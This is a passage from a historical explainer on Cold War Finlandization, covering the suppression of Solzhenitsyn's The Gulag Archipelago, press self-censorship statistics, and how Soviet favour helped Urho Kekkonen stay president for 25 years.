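Wrede's film was illegal to show in Finland, but the Alexander Solzhenitsyn novel it was based on had been on sale in Finnish since the 1960s. This was partly because the novel had first appeared in Moscow, with official approval, during the thaw under Khrushchev. But much of the difference came from procedure. A publisher could print a book first and face the consequences later, while a cinema needed approval from a civil servant, who had to consider foreign policy. Theatres didn't need prior approval either, so the Soviet side had to rely on persuasion when it wanted to stop a Finnish production of Jean-Paul Sartre's play *Dirty Hands*.

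### What the newspapers printed

The main study of the press is Esko Salminen's 1996 book *Vaikeneva valtiomahti?* ("The Silent Estate?"), which covers 1968 to 1991. According to English Phrasings' *The Silent Estate?*, a review of the book, he identifies people by name and reproduces the coverage he discusses. He concentrates on how the papers treated Solzhenitsyn's exile in 1974 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and on what they printed or left out about the Baltic states, especially Estonia.

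Salminen distinguishes passive self-censorship, out of worry for the country, from active self-censorship, for political advantage. The distinction is useful but hard to apply, because an article that an editor dropped from fear is as absent from the paper as one he dropped to please a party leader. Telling them apart requires letters, minutes or interviews, and editors interviewed by historians after 1991 have a strong motive to remember being worried for the country. The companies that stopped advertising in Uusi Suomi do not fit either category well, because they were protecting their exports.

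Counting what newspapers did publish avoids the question of motive. In *Illusions of Friendship?* (2004), Luostarinen and Suikkanen coded mentions of foreign states and international organisations in newspapers from across the political spectrum, published between 1945 and the end of the century. They classed a mention as positive if its context was alliance, friendship and cooperation, negative if it was distance, restriction or enmity, and mixed if it was both. The Soviet Union or Russia accounted for 222 mentions, 37.5 per cent of the total. The other counts below are calculated from the study's percentages.

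| Subject | Mentions | Positive | Negative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union or Russia | 222 | 172 (77.5%) | 18 (8.1%) | 32 (14.4%) |
| Western Europe and its institutions | about 74 | 40 (54.1%) | 21 (28.4%) | 13 (17.6%) |
| United States | about 31 | 17 (54.8%) | 14 (45.2%) | 0 |

Finnish newspapers were more than five times as likely to put the United States in a negative context as the Soviet Union. The gap was wider while the Soviet Union existed, because the only year with many negative mentions of it was 1995, when Finland had already joined the European Union and 30 per cent of its mentions were negative.

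These figures need careful reading because Luostarinen and Suikkanen chose mainly national celebration days, when newspapers print solemn editorials about the country's place in the world. An editorial that praised the FCMA Treaty would count as a positive mention of the Soviet Union. The 77.5 per cent is therefore a good measure of how thoroughly the press had adopted the official language of friendship, but not of what readers learned about the Soviet Union on ordinary days. The American sample is also small.

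The same caution applies to their most striking result. In 1968, the year Soviet troops occupied Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union hardly appeared in the sample. Luostarinen and Suikkanen guess that editors had nothing positive to say and no courage to say anything negative. That is plausible for Independence Day in December, more than three months after the invasion, but it does not mean that the newspapers ignored the invasion in August. Comment on an invasion is easier to leave out than news of it, so the editorials probably omitted the most.

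Coverage of the Baltic states changed most. The Soviet Union had annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and Estonians speak a language close to Finnish. Perendi (2021), in *The Dominoes Rise*, recalls that when he moved to Finland in 1970, people knew almost nothing about Latvia and Lithuania and often confused the two. He later filled about thirty files with clippings about the three countries, from the conservative Uusi Suomi and Aamulehti to the communist Tiedonantaja. He concludes that by the end of the 1980s the press strongly supported Baltic independence, while official policy was indifferent. Perendi is the son of Estonian exiles and was collecting articles about a cause he cared for, so his files can't establish how often newspapers avoided the subject. They are still evidence that editors had stopped following the government's position before the Soviet Union collapsed.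 This was much safer under Gorbachev, because Soviet newspapers were by then discussing the same events.

### The Gulag Archipelago

Tammi, a large Helsinki publisher, had published Solzhenitsyn's earlier books in Finnish. He had won the Nobel Prize in 1970, and *The Gulag Archipelago*, his history of the Soviet labour camps, came out in Russian in Paris at the end of 1973. Tammi planned to publish a Finnish translation in 1974. In February of that year, the Soviet authorities expelled Solzhenitsyn and flew him to Frankfurt.

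The foreign minister, Ahti Karjalainen, then told the weekly Suomen Kuvalehti that the Soviet Union might see publication of the book as an unfriendly act by Tammi. He added that Soviet authorities had asked Finnish officials about particular books before, and that publishers had dropped some of them because publication seemed unwise. In parliament Heimo Rekonen, a member of the communist-led Finnish People's Democratic League, asked what the government would do to stop such anti-Soviet agitation. The prime minister, the Social Democrat Kalevi Sorsa, wrote to Tammi's board asking it not to publish the book in Finnish, and Tammi dropped it.

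Publicly, however, Tammi said that it had consulted the people responsible for foreign policy and that none of them had foreseen any harm from the book. If so, it is hard to see why Tammi did not go ahead. Raikas, who reports both versions, quotes the literary scholar Pekka Pesonen as saying that nobody has investigated the affair properly but that there was evidently pressure from the highest political level. In 2015 Hannu Harju, a publishing manager at Tammi, attributed the decision mainly to the fame that the Nobel Prize had brought Solzhenitsyn. That is compatible with political pressure, because a book that offended the Soviet Union would attract more attention if its author was famous.

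Publishers talked about the pressure quite openly. Jarl Hellemann, Tammi's managing director, said that the demands of "foreign policy realism" prevented him from acting as an ideal publisher would. Hannu Tarmio, who ran the rival WSOY, said that Soviet politicians regarded the big Finnish publishers as part of the country's overall policy. Finland got much of its oil from the Soviet Union, and during the oil crisis Tarmio asked whether a publisher would want to see books turn off the oil taps. There is no sign that anyone in Moscow had threatened to cut off the oil over a book. But he could not be sure, and a publisher who feared for the national oil supply would see a great risk in publishing a single book.

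The Swedish firm Wahlström & Widstrand still published the first volume in Finnish in 1974, in a translation by Esa Adrian. Readers in Finland could also buy the book in Swedish, the country's other official language. The firm did not publish the second volume in Finnish. Its reasons are unclear, but in November 1975 the journalist Andres Küng suggested in the Stockholm newspaper Svenska Dagbladet that Finlandization was reaching Sweden. Kustannuspiste, a small publisher in Tampere, brought out the second volume in 1976 and the third in 1978.

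Tammi's decision is closer to censorship than to self-censorship if the test is whether anyone gave an instruction about a particular text, since the prime minister had written to the board about this book. But his letter was only a request, and he could not have stopped publication. Kustannuspiste, a small publisher, ignored the government's view and stayed in business long enough to finish the set, which showed that the large publishers that gave up the book had misjudged what could be published. Tammi, however, was larger than Kustannuspiste, had more to lose, and had to decide in the most difficult month.

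Other titles fared worse, partly because they had no Nobel laureate's name to attract a second publisher. WSOY had *A History of Russia*, by the American historian Nicholas Riasanovsky, translated and put it on its list, but then abandoned it. WSOY published George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in 1950 without a passage critical of Soviet persecution, and the complete text appeared in Finnish only in 1999. Raija Mattila-Laiho, who made the new translation, told Raikas that she had not found the cuts very shocking. The justice ministry examined *Animal Farm*, which did not appear in Finnish until 1969. Raikas also cites the long absence of a Finnish edition of the comic book *Tintin in the Land of the Soviets*, but that is weak evidence, because its author, Hergé, was embarrassed by it and refused for decades to let anyone reprint it.

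Pesonen found that Finland published far fewer books by Soviet dissidents and émigrés than other Western countries did. Yet at the peak, Russian works made up nearly a fifth of all translated books published in Finland.

### Schoolbooks and the Winter War

The Winter War was a harder subject than the labour camps, because every Finnish family knew about it. About 90,000 Finnish soldiers died between 1939 and 1945, and refugees from the lost territories lived all over the country. No editor or teacher could have kept the war itself quiet, but who had started it was a delicate subject. The Soviet Union maintained that Finnish artillery had fired first, on the border village of Mainila, so a Finnish schoolbook that described an unprovoked Soviet attack implied that Finland's treaty partner was lying.

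Some Finns also put part of the blame for the Winter War on their own government, and this view did not come from Moscow. Paasikivi, who had led the negotiations with Stalin in the autumn of 1939, later called it "Erkko's war", after Eljas Erkko, the foreign minister who had refused to give ground and who ran Helsingin Sanomat after the war. Paasikivi seems to have meant it, and historians can reasonably argue about whether concessions would have prevented the attack. But when a politician's sincere opinion is also the convenient one, readers cannot easily tell who believes it and who has adopted it for safety.

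Children had less access to other accounts than adults did. Public libraries kept the camp memoirs off their open shelves until 1958, and Riasanovsky's book, a textbook at many American universities, was not available in Finnish at the time. The greatest scandal over teaching arose in Pirkkala, a municipality next to Tampere, where schools taught history between 1973 and 1975 from a duplicated handout written from a Marxist point of view. The teachers and officials behind it were Finnish radicals acting on their own convictions. When the handout became public it caused a national row, which would not have happened if the whole country had accepted the Soviet version of history.

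### How complete was the silence?

Finnish silence about the Soviet Union was incomplete, and laws helped enforce it. UpNorth's *Manipulated Minds* describes the silence as total and calls whitewashing the Soviet Union a "national custom". It claims that Finlandization needed no laws, but the film board and the 1948 amendment show that this is wrong. It also claims that any action against the spirit of Soviet friendship failed without official censorship or punishment, but the Tampere edition of *The Gulag Archipelago* is a counterexample.

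A documentary series that Yle broadcast in 2021 made a more careful version of this claim, that the whole elite was Finlandized throughout the Cold War. Kortti wrote partly in reply to it. He points out that in the 1950s Finnish newspapers reported the Hungarian uprising much as other Western papers did, and that Helsingin Sanomat was defiant enough for Khrushchev to complain to Kekkonen that Finnish writers were digging in the dustbins of history. All the main non-communist newspapers used articles and photographs from the United States Information Service. This material was anti-communist but usually avoided attacking the Soviet Union directly, so its use is evidence both of American influence and of how much criticism the editors thought they could print.

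Later, too, a Finn who wanted to read criticism of the Soviet Union could find it. Alanen (2011), in an online film diary, remembers reading Koestler, Orwell and Solzhenitsyn as a schoolboy in the 1960s, along with the best-selling anti-Soviet books of the former Finnish communist leader Arvo Tuominen. He says that shops and libraries stocked such books without difficulty, and that *The Gulag Archipelago* was the most prominently displayed book in Tampere, where he lived. Tampere was also the home town of the book's publisher, so the town may not have been typical. The book later went out of print for years. When the novelist Sofi Oksanen's firm reissued it in 2012, the 3,000 copies sold out in a few days, according to Books from Finland's *Solzhenitsyn and Silberfeldt* (2012).

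Popular magazines operated under looser rules than the serious press. By one estimate, almost every literate person in Finland read the scandal magazine Hymy ("Smile") in the early 1970s. *The Soviet Union and Soviet citizens in Finnish magazines* (Saarinen, 2014) compares Hymy's unofficial, often undocumented stories about the Soviet Union to folk tales, which let readers vent feelings that had no other outlet. Diplomats could dismiss such stories as gossip, which probably made them tolerable but also made them a poor substitute for reporting.

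Finns could even read about the self-censorship. In 1974 the magazine Suomen Kuvalehti ran a long article on Tammi's decision, calling it an example of self-censorship and Finlandization. For *Through Rose or Blue and White Glasses?*, Lounasmeri (2013) started from the premise that some editors had managed to report critically, and interviewed former editors-in-chief and studied their papers' coverage of major Soviet events to find out how.

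Editors defended their restraint as a way to stay free. Salminen largely accepts this, arguing that for many of them self-censorship was a strategy that preserved press freedom and eventually backfired on the Soviet side. On this view, a paper that softened its comments gave the Soviet embassy no grounds to demand prosecutions or tighter laws, and so kept its independence, its readers and its ability to print the facts. Nordenstreng goes further, describing a widely supported culture of consensus and self-regulation that opponents called self-censorship. He was not a neutral observer, since from 1976 to 1990 he was president of the International Organization of Journalists, which belonged to the Soviet sphere of influence. Critics called him a useful idiot.

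The editors' defence has some merit, because Finland came out of the Cold War with privately owned newspapers, no censor's office and journalists who could cover the Baltic independence movements enthusiastically. But the strategy should have ended when the danger did. Salminen himself noted in 1996, five years after the Soviet Union dissolved, that the Finnish press was still silent about whether Finland should join NATO, and that Max Jakobson was almost alone in raising the question. Newspapers may simply have agreed with the government that the country should stay out of alliances. If they did not, they were still being cautious about an embassy that no longer represented the Soviet Union.

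## How did Soviet favour help Urho Kekkonen stay president for 25 years?

Soviet leaders helped Kekkonen mainly by making the alternatives to him look dangerous. In 1958 they helped bring down a government led by the man Kekkonen had narrowly beaten to the presidency. In 1961 they sent a diplomatic note that ended the campaign of his strongest challenger. By 1973 most of the Finnish parliament was willing to extend his term without an election. Kekkonen also owed his 25 years to a powerful office without a term limit and to his own skill in managing the political parties. These causes are hard to separate, because he used his Soviet connections to manage the parties.

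According to Suomen presidentit, a Finnish website of presidential biographies, Kekkonen fought on the anti-communist side in the civil war of 1918 and worked for the security police as a young man. He also belonged to the Academic Karelia Society, which wanted Finland to annex Soviet territory. He changed course in late 1942, when he moved towards the politicians who wanted Finland out of the war. As prime minister in the early 1950s, he found that good relations with the Soviet Union also protected him at home, and he repeatedly used them to fend off attempts to bring down his cabinets.

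### A strong office and a narrow win

The 1919 constitution put the president in charge of foreign relations and made him commander-in-chief. He appointed governments and senior civil servants, could dissolve parliament, and could serve any number of six-year terms. Voters chose 300 electors, who chose the president. Arter argues in *From Finlandisation and post-Finlandisation to the end of Finlandisation?* that these rules let Kekkonen run relations with Moscow personally, interpret Soviet thinking for everyone else and direct domestic politics to match. The power of appointment was probably the most useful, because Kekkonen both reported what Moscow would accept and decided whom to ask to form a government.

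Kekkonen lost the 1950 presidential election to the incumbent, Paasikivi, by 62 electoral votes to 171. In 1956 he beat the Social Democrat Karl-August Fagerholm by 151 to 149. The Soviet Union had agreed to return the naval base at Porkkala, near Helsinki, in 1955, while Kekkonen was prime minister. This may well have helped him, but in so close a vote almost anything could have made the difference. He was not yet a dominant figure, and the trade unions began a general strike on the day he took office.

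### The Night Frost of 1958

Moscow had several grievances against Fagerholm's party, the Social Democrats. They had strongly supported the war against the Soviet Union, and they competed with the communists for control of the trade unions. In 1957 a faction hostile to Moscow took over the party, and the defeated leaders left to found their own party with Soviet backing. The next year Fagerholm formed a five-party coalition that included the conservative National Coalition but left out the communist-led People's Democratic League, which had just become the largest group in parliament.

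According to *"Finlandization" in Action*, a study for the CIA (Ekedahl, 1972), Moscow responded by withdrawing its ambassador, attacking the government in the press, cutting off crude oil deliveries and delaying trade agreements. Trade between the two countries fell by 20 per cent and did not regain its 1957 level until 1962, though politics may not explain all of so long a fall. Fagerholm's government resigned before the end of the year. When Kekkonen visited the Soviet Union soon afterwards, Nikita Khrushchev told him that relations had suffered a "freeze" because the Social Democrats, known for their hatred of the Soviet Union, had led the government. Finns call the episode the Night Frost.

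Moscow exercised this veto through visible measures, and Khrushchev himself gave the reason. Afterwards Moscow rarely had to enforce it. According to Ekedahl, the Finns concluded that they could not keep a government the Soviets found unacceptable, and chose not to test that conclusion again.

Kekkonen's old party, the Agrarians (later the Centre Party), gained the most. With the Social Democrats and the conservatives both out of favour with Moscow, the Agrarians governed almost alone for most of the time until 1966. The Finnish communists gained nothing. Moscow could keep its opponents out of office but had much more trouble getting the communists in, because no major party would govern with them unless the Social Democrats took part too.

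### The note of 1961

Several parties agreed on Olavi Honka, a former chancellor of justice, as their joint candidate against Kekkonen in the election of early 1962. In April 1961 Kekkonen was already planning to dissolve parliament to weaken this alliance, since parties competing for seats would find it harder to campaign together for a president. Soviet commentators and Kekkonen's Finnish supporters accused Honka of being anti-Soviet, and the Soviet newspaper Izvestia forecast another period of frost if he won.

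In a note to Finland on 30 October 1961, the Soviet government declared that West German rearmament had created a military threat that justified consultations under the 1948 treaty (Tervamäki 2014, *Apua Kekkoselle vai kansainvälisen politiikan sivutuote*). Finnish leaders had spent thirteen years trying to avoid such consultations.

On 1 November, during a state visit to the United States, Kekkonen told Western observers in Los Angeles that the note had brought nothing really new into relations with Moscow. Later that month he met Khrushchev in Novosibirsk, and Khrushchev agreed to put off the consultations. Honka also withdrew in November, and Kekkonen won the election easily.

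Honka probably would not have changed Finnish foreign policy much. Ekedahl observes that Soviet criticism damaged a Finnish candidate mainly by showing that Moscow would not accept him, whatever he intended to do. A voter could therefore agree with Honka's policies and still have a reason to vote for Kekkonen. According to Suomen presidentit, genuine opposition to Kekkonen disappeared after the crisis.

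### Did Kekkonen arrange the crisis himself?

Historians disagree about why the note came, though the usual view is that Soviet leaders wanted Kekkonen re-elected. Hannu Rautkallio's book on the crisis, whose title means "The Staging at Novosibirsk", goes much further and accuses Kekkonen of staging his rescue of the country by arrangement with the Soviet side. Juhani Suomi, who wrote a multi-volume biography of Kekkonen, treats the crisis as real and connects it with the tension over Germany, where the Berlin Wall had gone up that August. *Sins of the fathers* (Virkkula, 1993) discussed the two books together soon after they appeared.

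The dispute later became personal when Suomi accused Rautkallio of falsifying a source. In *Rautkalliolle ja Häikiölle* (2001), Suomi wrote that Rautkallio had joined the beginning of one British document to the end of another. Rautkallio rejected the charge in *Juhani Suomen tutkijamoraalista* and wrote that he had considered legal action. If Suomi is right, readers have reason to check Rautkallio's quotations carefully, but the charge does not settle what happened in 1961.

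The note arrived less than three months before the election and led Kekkonen's main rival, Honka, to withdraw, which suggests that Moscow meant to help Kekkonen. It is harder to show that Kekkonen arranged it. He already had a plan for splitting Honka's alliance, and the note exposed him to the consultations he most wanted to avoid. If Khrushchev had insisted on holding them, Kekkonen could no longer have credibly claimed that he could manage Moscow.

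He was, however, capable of stage-managing events with Soviet diplomats. Väyrynen, in *Paineet kasvavat*, describes how Kekkonen and two colleagues agreed on a five-step plan with the Soviet ambassador in May 1974, during negotiations on European security, to get Moscow the text it wanted. In one step, Moscow would reject wording that it had originally supplied. Kekkonen and the ambassador did not tell the head of the Soviet delegation about the plan. This makes Rautkallio's accusation less far-fetched, but a joint manoeuvre over a text in 1974 is weak evidence about a military scare thirteen years earlier. Most likely, the Soviet leaders had more than one purpose, including Kekkonen's re-election, and he took advantage of a crisis he had not ordered.

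### Parties kept out for "general reasons"

In the 1970s the National Coalition, the populist Finnish Rural Party and the small Christian League could not enter government, whatever their election results. Finns said these parties were "offside", or were left out for "general reasons". Arter explains that both phrases meant somebody in high places found the parties unacceptable.

The phrase left open whether the objection came from Moscow or from the president. That suited Kekkonen, who required parties to be "reliable" in foreign policy before they could govern. In practice, this meant supporting both Kekkonen and his foreign policy, so a politician who wanted Finland to stay on good terms with the Soviet Union under a different president could fail the test.

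Sometimes the Soviet side made its wishes clear. After voters moved to the right in the 1970 election, the Soviets indicated that they would view any change in the governing coalition unfavourably, and the same parties formed a coalition again. The evidence is more mixed for 1979, when the conservative National Coalition won its best result up to then but stayed out of government. Viktor Vladimirov, the KGB's senior officer in Helsinki, would apparently have accepted the party in government, or at least ministers known to come from it. The ambassador, Vladimir Stepanov, had probably written an article against it in Pravda before the vote. With the Soviet embassy divided, Finnish politicians who wanted the party in government would have had an argument to use, so Soviet opposition alone does not explain its exclusion.

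Politicians excluded from government learned that they needed a Soviet contact. By 1965 the Social Democrats had been out of power for seven years, and their leaders feared that the party would stagnate. Väinö Leskinen, once a leader of its anti-Soviet faction, began talks with Yuri Voronin, a former first secretary at the Soviet embassy. The first meetings went badly. Voronin complained of the party's hostility, and Leskinen repeatedly promised friendship. According to Ekedahl, the two sides agreed that December to stop criticising each other. The Soviet Union would not oppose Social Democrats in government after the 1966 election, and Leskinen presumably accepted the communists as partners. Both the Social Democrats and the communists entered the government in 1966. The Social Democrats had done well in the election and had a good claim to office, but they had first negotiated their return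 with a foreign power.

Such contacts became normal for ambitious politicians, diplomats and business leaders. Finns called a politician's regular contact at the embassy a *kotiryssä*, or "house Russian", though Arter uses the word for the Finnish confidants. Moscow's favour could advance a career, and people seen as untrustworthy in foreign policy could lose theirs. Tankmar Horn, a leading figure in trade with the Soviet Union, recalled that Vladimirov was worth turning to with a problem.

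No Finnish politician had better Soviet contacts than Kekkonen. Väyrynen, a political scientist who advised the Social Democrats on foreign policy, uses Kekkonen's diaries to show that Kekkonen sometimes met Soviet representatives almost daily. One of them, Mikhail Kotov, had been his contact since just after the war. Kekkonen often didn't tell the Finnish foreign ministry or the army about these meetings. He therefore knew more than his rivals about what the Soviets intended, and had a way to influence it. Ahti Karjalainen, for many years his closest associate, built a similar network in the hope of becoming president, and Kekkonen increasingly saw him as a competitor.

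### Four more years without an election

In 1968 Kekkonen won a third term, which ran until March 1974. The argument about the next term began in early 1972, when Karjalainen, then foreign minister, proposed that Kekkonen continue. Kekkonen announced that he would not be a candidate in the 1974 election, so parties that wanted to keep him had to find a way to do so without an election.

The Social Democrats wanted parliament to choose the president instead of the electors, but too few members of parliament agreed. In April 1972 the National Coalition's members proposed a consultative referendum alongside that autumn's local elections. The government refused. The parties then settled on an exceptional law, which departs from the constitution in a single case without changing its text. It would extend Kekkonen's term by four years, and he agreed to this.

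Because the law extending Kekkonen's term departed from the constitution, it had to pass in the same way as a constitutional amendment. Normally such a bill waited until after the next parliamentary election and needed the new parliament's approval. Parliament could avoid the wait by declaring the bill urgent with five-sixths of the votes cast and then passing it with two-thirds. Eduskunta's *Tasavallan Presidentin toimikauden jatkaminen*, the Finnish parliament's transcript of the final debate, records both votes just after midnight on 18 January 1973. Each time 170 members voted in favour and 28 against, with one blank vote.

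The five-sixths rule made the result closer than it looks. If the blank vote counted, the supporters needed 166 votes, and they got 170. Twelve of those came from the Finnish People's Unity Party, which had recently broken away from the Rural Party. If the twelve had voted with their old party, the bill would have failed. Veikko Vennamo, the Rural Party's leader, claimed that large sums of taxpayers' money had lured them away. Another member called out that Vennamo himself had driven them out.

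The parties gave different reasons for their votes:

| Party | Position | Reasons given in the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | For | Europe was changing and Finland needed the same foreign policy and the same leader |
| People's Democratic League (communist-led) | For | Friendship with the Soviet Union; it still opposed a trade agreement with the EEC |
| Centre Party | For | Kekkonen's achievements in foreign policy |
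| National Coalition | Divided, majority for | Finland needed a lasting trade arrangement and a united foreign policy |
| Swedish People's Party | For, two members against | Trade, European security and the need to bow to realities |
| Liberals | For | The national interest came before a party congress decision in favour of an ordinary election |
| Finnish People's Unity Party | For | A new president might put foreign policy in doubt, though the party preferred direct elections |
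| Rural Party | Against | The people had a right to vote |

Vennamo argued that if the great majority of Finns approved of Kekkonen's foreign policy, as the bill's supporters said, an election would not endanger it. He said there was no emergency because Finland's position had never been stronger, and asked when the people could vote if not now. He also reported that the legal experts who gave written opinions to the constitutional committee had unanimously found the bill improper. A member of the communist-led group shouted that this was false. Eino Uusitalo of the Centre Party answered, correctly, that parliament was following the constitution's own procedure, but the objection was to using that procedure to cancel an election for the benefit of one man.

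Supporters of the bill often attacked its opponents' motives. Aitio, speaking for the People's Democratic League, said that the far right had revealed its implacable hatred of friendship with the Soviet Union. Vennamo protested that wanting a Nordic kind of democracy did not make anyone a right-wing extremist. Parliament had already ejected him and two Rural Party colleagues from the chamber and was about to punish them for their conduct. They complained that nobody would tell them which words had caused offence. When one of them said that somebody had removed a word from the minutes of a speech by the conservative Tuure Junnila, who had compared Kekkonen to a poor devil, the Speaker interrupted him and suspended the sitting.

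### Did Moscow make his staying a condition?

Finland wanted a free trade agreement with the European Economic Community (EEC) because Britain, a major export market, was joining. Forest products made up about 60 per cent of Finnish exports to the West, and the industry would have suffered badly without an agreement. Finnish negotiators initialled the text in July 1972. Kekkonen then postponed the signing under Soviet pressure, which left the negotiators close to tears with rage.

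Arter may be right that Moscow made the agreement conditional on Kekkonen staying in office, but he offers little evidence. The only work he cites in that passage is a 1980 book by Junnila, one of the 28 who voted against the law. He also notes that Soviet sources from the Brezhnev period remain unavailable, so historians cannot check what the Soviet leaders told each other.

The CIA study, written in August 1972, describes a more indirect connection. Ekedahl attributes the plan to prolong Kekkonen's term largely to the importance of Soviet trust, because Finnish promises that nothing would change were more believable from a man the Soviets knew. On this account, Finnish politicians were offering reassurance that Moscow may not have asked for. Väyrynen identifies a different Soviet condition, that the two countries' leaders should agree on the deal between themselves. That would have been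 easier with Kekkonen in office, but it was not a demand for an extra term.

Soviet pressure against the trade agreement continued after parliament passed the law extending Kekkonen's term in January 1973, which also counts against a simple bargain. In September the Soviet Communist Party sent the Social Democrats a stern letter urging them to reject the agreement. On 5 October Stepanov told Kekkonen that it was the most serious blow to relations since 1948. Finland went ahead that autumn, after Kekkonen had given further assurances and agreed with a Soviet delegation on a statement for parliament to make, so his staying was at most one of several conditions.

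Few members of parliament could say openly that they were voting to satisfy Moscow, because the 1948 treaty forbade the Soviet Union to interfere in Finnish affairs. Vennamo used this against prime minister Kalevi Sorsa, who had accused the bill's opponents of fighting against friendship with the Soviet Union, although they asked only for an election. Vennamo said Sorsa's accusation could only mean that the Soviet leaders wanted Finns to lose their vote, and he accused Sorsa of insulting those leaders. Aitio came closest to describing a bargain when he remarked that some right-wing members supported Kekkonen to secure the EEC agreement.

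There is good evidence that many Finns thought Kekkonen's presence would help the agreement, but only weak evidence that Moscow demanded that he stay. There is no sign that Moscow demanded the cancellation of the election. Kekkonen would very probably have won, so the Soviet Union would have kept its preferred president anyway. The parties gave up the election because he refused to stand in it.

### What else kept him in office

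Kekkonen was popular, but he faced no serious electoral contest after 1961. In 1973, Social Democratic and Centre speakers claimed that the great majority of the people supported him, and they may well have been right. His admirers presented him as a man of the people who skied, fished and knew how to deal with the Kremlin. But Soviet pressure had removed the strongest rival of his career, and many voters had come to believe that any successor would be a risk. Their support was sincere, but it was partly a result of Soviet favour.

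Kekkonen's skill with people did not depend on his influence in Moscow. He kept in touch with old university friends and with the men he hunted and skied with. He invited promising young intellectuals to his residence, Tamminiemi, for what people called "children's parties", and helped trusted supporters into careers in business, the civil service and all the large parties. He also wrote many letters, whose recipients understood what he expected of them.

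His rivals' weaknesses also helped him. The Social Democrats thought Karjalainen, who drank heavily, unfit for the presidency, and needed Kekkonen to keep him out of it. Kekkonen found Sorsa useful against Karjalainen and the right wing of Sorsa's party. The Social Democrats thus had a domestic reason to support the 1973 law, apart from Soviet wishes. The constitution also helped Kekkonen because it did not limit him to two terms. Such a limit would have ended his presidency in 1968. But the constitution alone does not explain his long rule, because Paasikivi held the same office and used it differently.

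### The broker's bargain

Kekkonen's position depended on Finns relying on him to know what Moscow would tolerate, and on Moscow relying on him to keep Finland predictable. A Soviet official said in January 1970 that "as long as Kekkonen remains chief of state, all will go well". This gave Kekkonen leverage over the Soviets, because he could threaten to leave. In 1970 he told them that he would not continue as president if they stopped recognising Finnish neutrality, and he threatened to leave again on a state visit in 1977.

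Kekkonen could also resist the Soviets on smaller matters. Late in 1970 he objected to the meddling of their ambassador, Aleksei Belyakov. Moscow hurried to placate him, and Belyakov soon left Helsinki. But Väyrynen suspects that the Soviet foreign ministry and the KGB were glad to be rid of an ambassador who represented the rival party apparatus, so Kekkonen may have won partly because he had allies in Moscow.

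Väyrynen concludes that Kekkonen often conceded more than was proper, but that the trust he had built up may have saved Finland from harsher pressure. This is a fair defence of his foreign policy, but Kekkonen also had a personal stake in keeping that trust. According to Väyrynen, he valued Moscow's confidence for its own sake and would have given up economic ties with the West if they had damaged his standing there. In July 1973 he assured Kotov that Finland would forgo its economic gains in the West if it ever had to choose between them and its existing foreign policy. A president with less to lose personally in Moscow might have bargained harder. Critics charged that Kekkonen gave the Soviets what they wanted before they knew they wanted it, which is anticipatory compliance.

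Kekkonen won again in 1978, in an election that *Suomen presidentit* calls merely a show. By then his health was failing and he had memory lapses, but he was still considering another term. In April 1981 people around him signalled that the prime minister, Mauno Koivisto, should resign. Koivisto refused, saying that a government needed the confidence of parliament, not of the president. Kekkonen fell visibly ill on a fishing trip to Iceland in August, went on sick leave in September and resigned in October. Time's *Finland* says that the resignation letter was written in a shaky hand, and that his supporters believed only he could have kept the country from being absorbed by the Soviet Union.

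Koivisto won the election that followed. Kekkonen had regarded him as a rival and found him difficult, yet relations with the Soviet Union continued much as before. Koivisto received Vladimirov in his office as the contact chosen by Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, and the arrangement worked smoothly. So by 1982 Finland could manage without Kekkonen. This does not show that Honka would have managed as well in 1962, when the Berlin Wall was a few months old and Khrushchev was already angry with Honka's backers.

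## How much did Moscow impose, and how much did Finns impose on themselves?

It is hard to say whether Finland needed to defer to Moscow as much as it did. Moscow certainly imposed some of the deference, most plainly when it cut off oil and helped bring down Fagerholm's government in 1958. In 1970 it kept Finland out of Nordek, a proposed Nordic customs union. But Finns also imposed a good deal on each other that, as far as historians know, Moscow had not asked for.

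### A country without full sovereignty

Laqueur, in *The Political Psychology of Appeasement*, a 1980 book of essays, defined Finlandization as a loss of sovereignty under the cloak of friendly relations with the Soviet Union. He listed what Finland had to accept to stay out of the Soviet Union. It could not oppose any major Soviet initiative abroad or make commitments without Soviet approval. It could have an army only within limits that Moscow set, and only parties that Moscow approved could govern. Finland had to trade with the communist bloc, though Moscow pressed this less consistently. Finns also had to deny that any of this was happening.

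Some of this is too simple. The limit on the army, for instance, came from the 1947 peace treaty, which the Western Allies also endorsed. Laqueur called Finland "both independent and free" compared with Eastern Europe, with ten parties, no political prisoners and a mostly private economy. He thought concessions in foreign policy alone might have been bearable, but he objected to the idea that politicians, editors and private citizens all had to behave "responsibly" or endanger the country. He asked whether Finns had gone further than geography required.

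When part of Laqueur's work appeared in Finland in 1978, dozens of articles attacked it. By his own account, some Finns wondered whether "Laqueur" was a pseudonym for Brzezinski or Kissinger, others looked for the traitors who had sent him translations from the Finnish press, and interviewers kept mentioning his Jewish connections. He tells this as a funny story, and he was a party to the quarrel. He also quotes several Finnish academics who had already called their own country autocratic or undemocratic, so the subject was not forbidden.

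Ekedahl found in a 1972 study for the CIA that the Soviet Union had a "virtual veto" over which people and parties could govern Finland, although it had very few direct controls. There were no Soviet troops in Finland, the country was outside the Warsaw Pact, and other parties kept the communists away from the police and the army. Soviet influence came from the threat of a hostile reaction and from a state of mind in which Finns had stopped asking what Moscow would actually do in a given case and accepted a high level of Soviet influence as inevitable.

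Meanwhile, an invasion had become steadily less likely since the 1940s, and the Soviet share of Finnish exports had fallen from about 18 per cent in 1960 to about 12 per cent. If Ekedahl was right, Finns were staying cautious even as the reasons for caution weakened. But the economic part of her argument soon became out of date. Time's *Pressures and profits of a special relationship with the Soviets*, from around the end of Kekkonen's presidency, forecast that the Soviet Union would take 24.6 per cent of Finnish exports that year. Finland paid for Soviet oil with manufactured goods and construction work, and its economy was growing faster than those of most industrial countries. Finns wanted this trade, even though it gave Moscow leverage.

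Euromaidan Press' *"Finlandization" was malignant for Finland and might be even worse for Ukraine* (2022) puts more weight on force. It argues that the FCMA Treaty rested on Soviet military superiority in the Baltic region and forced Finland to align its foreign policy, and increasingly its domestic policy, with Moscow. But it also calls the treaty a "fatwa" whose interpretation was the basis of every major foreign policy dispute among Finnish politicians, which suggests that Finns also used the treaty against each other.

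### Prudence and what it protected

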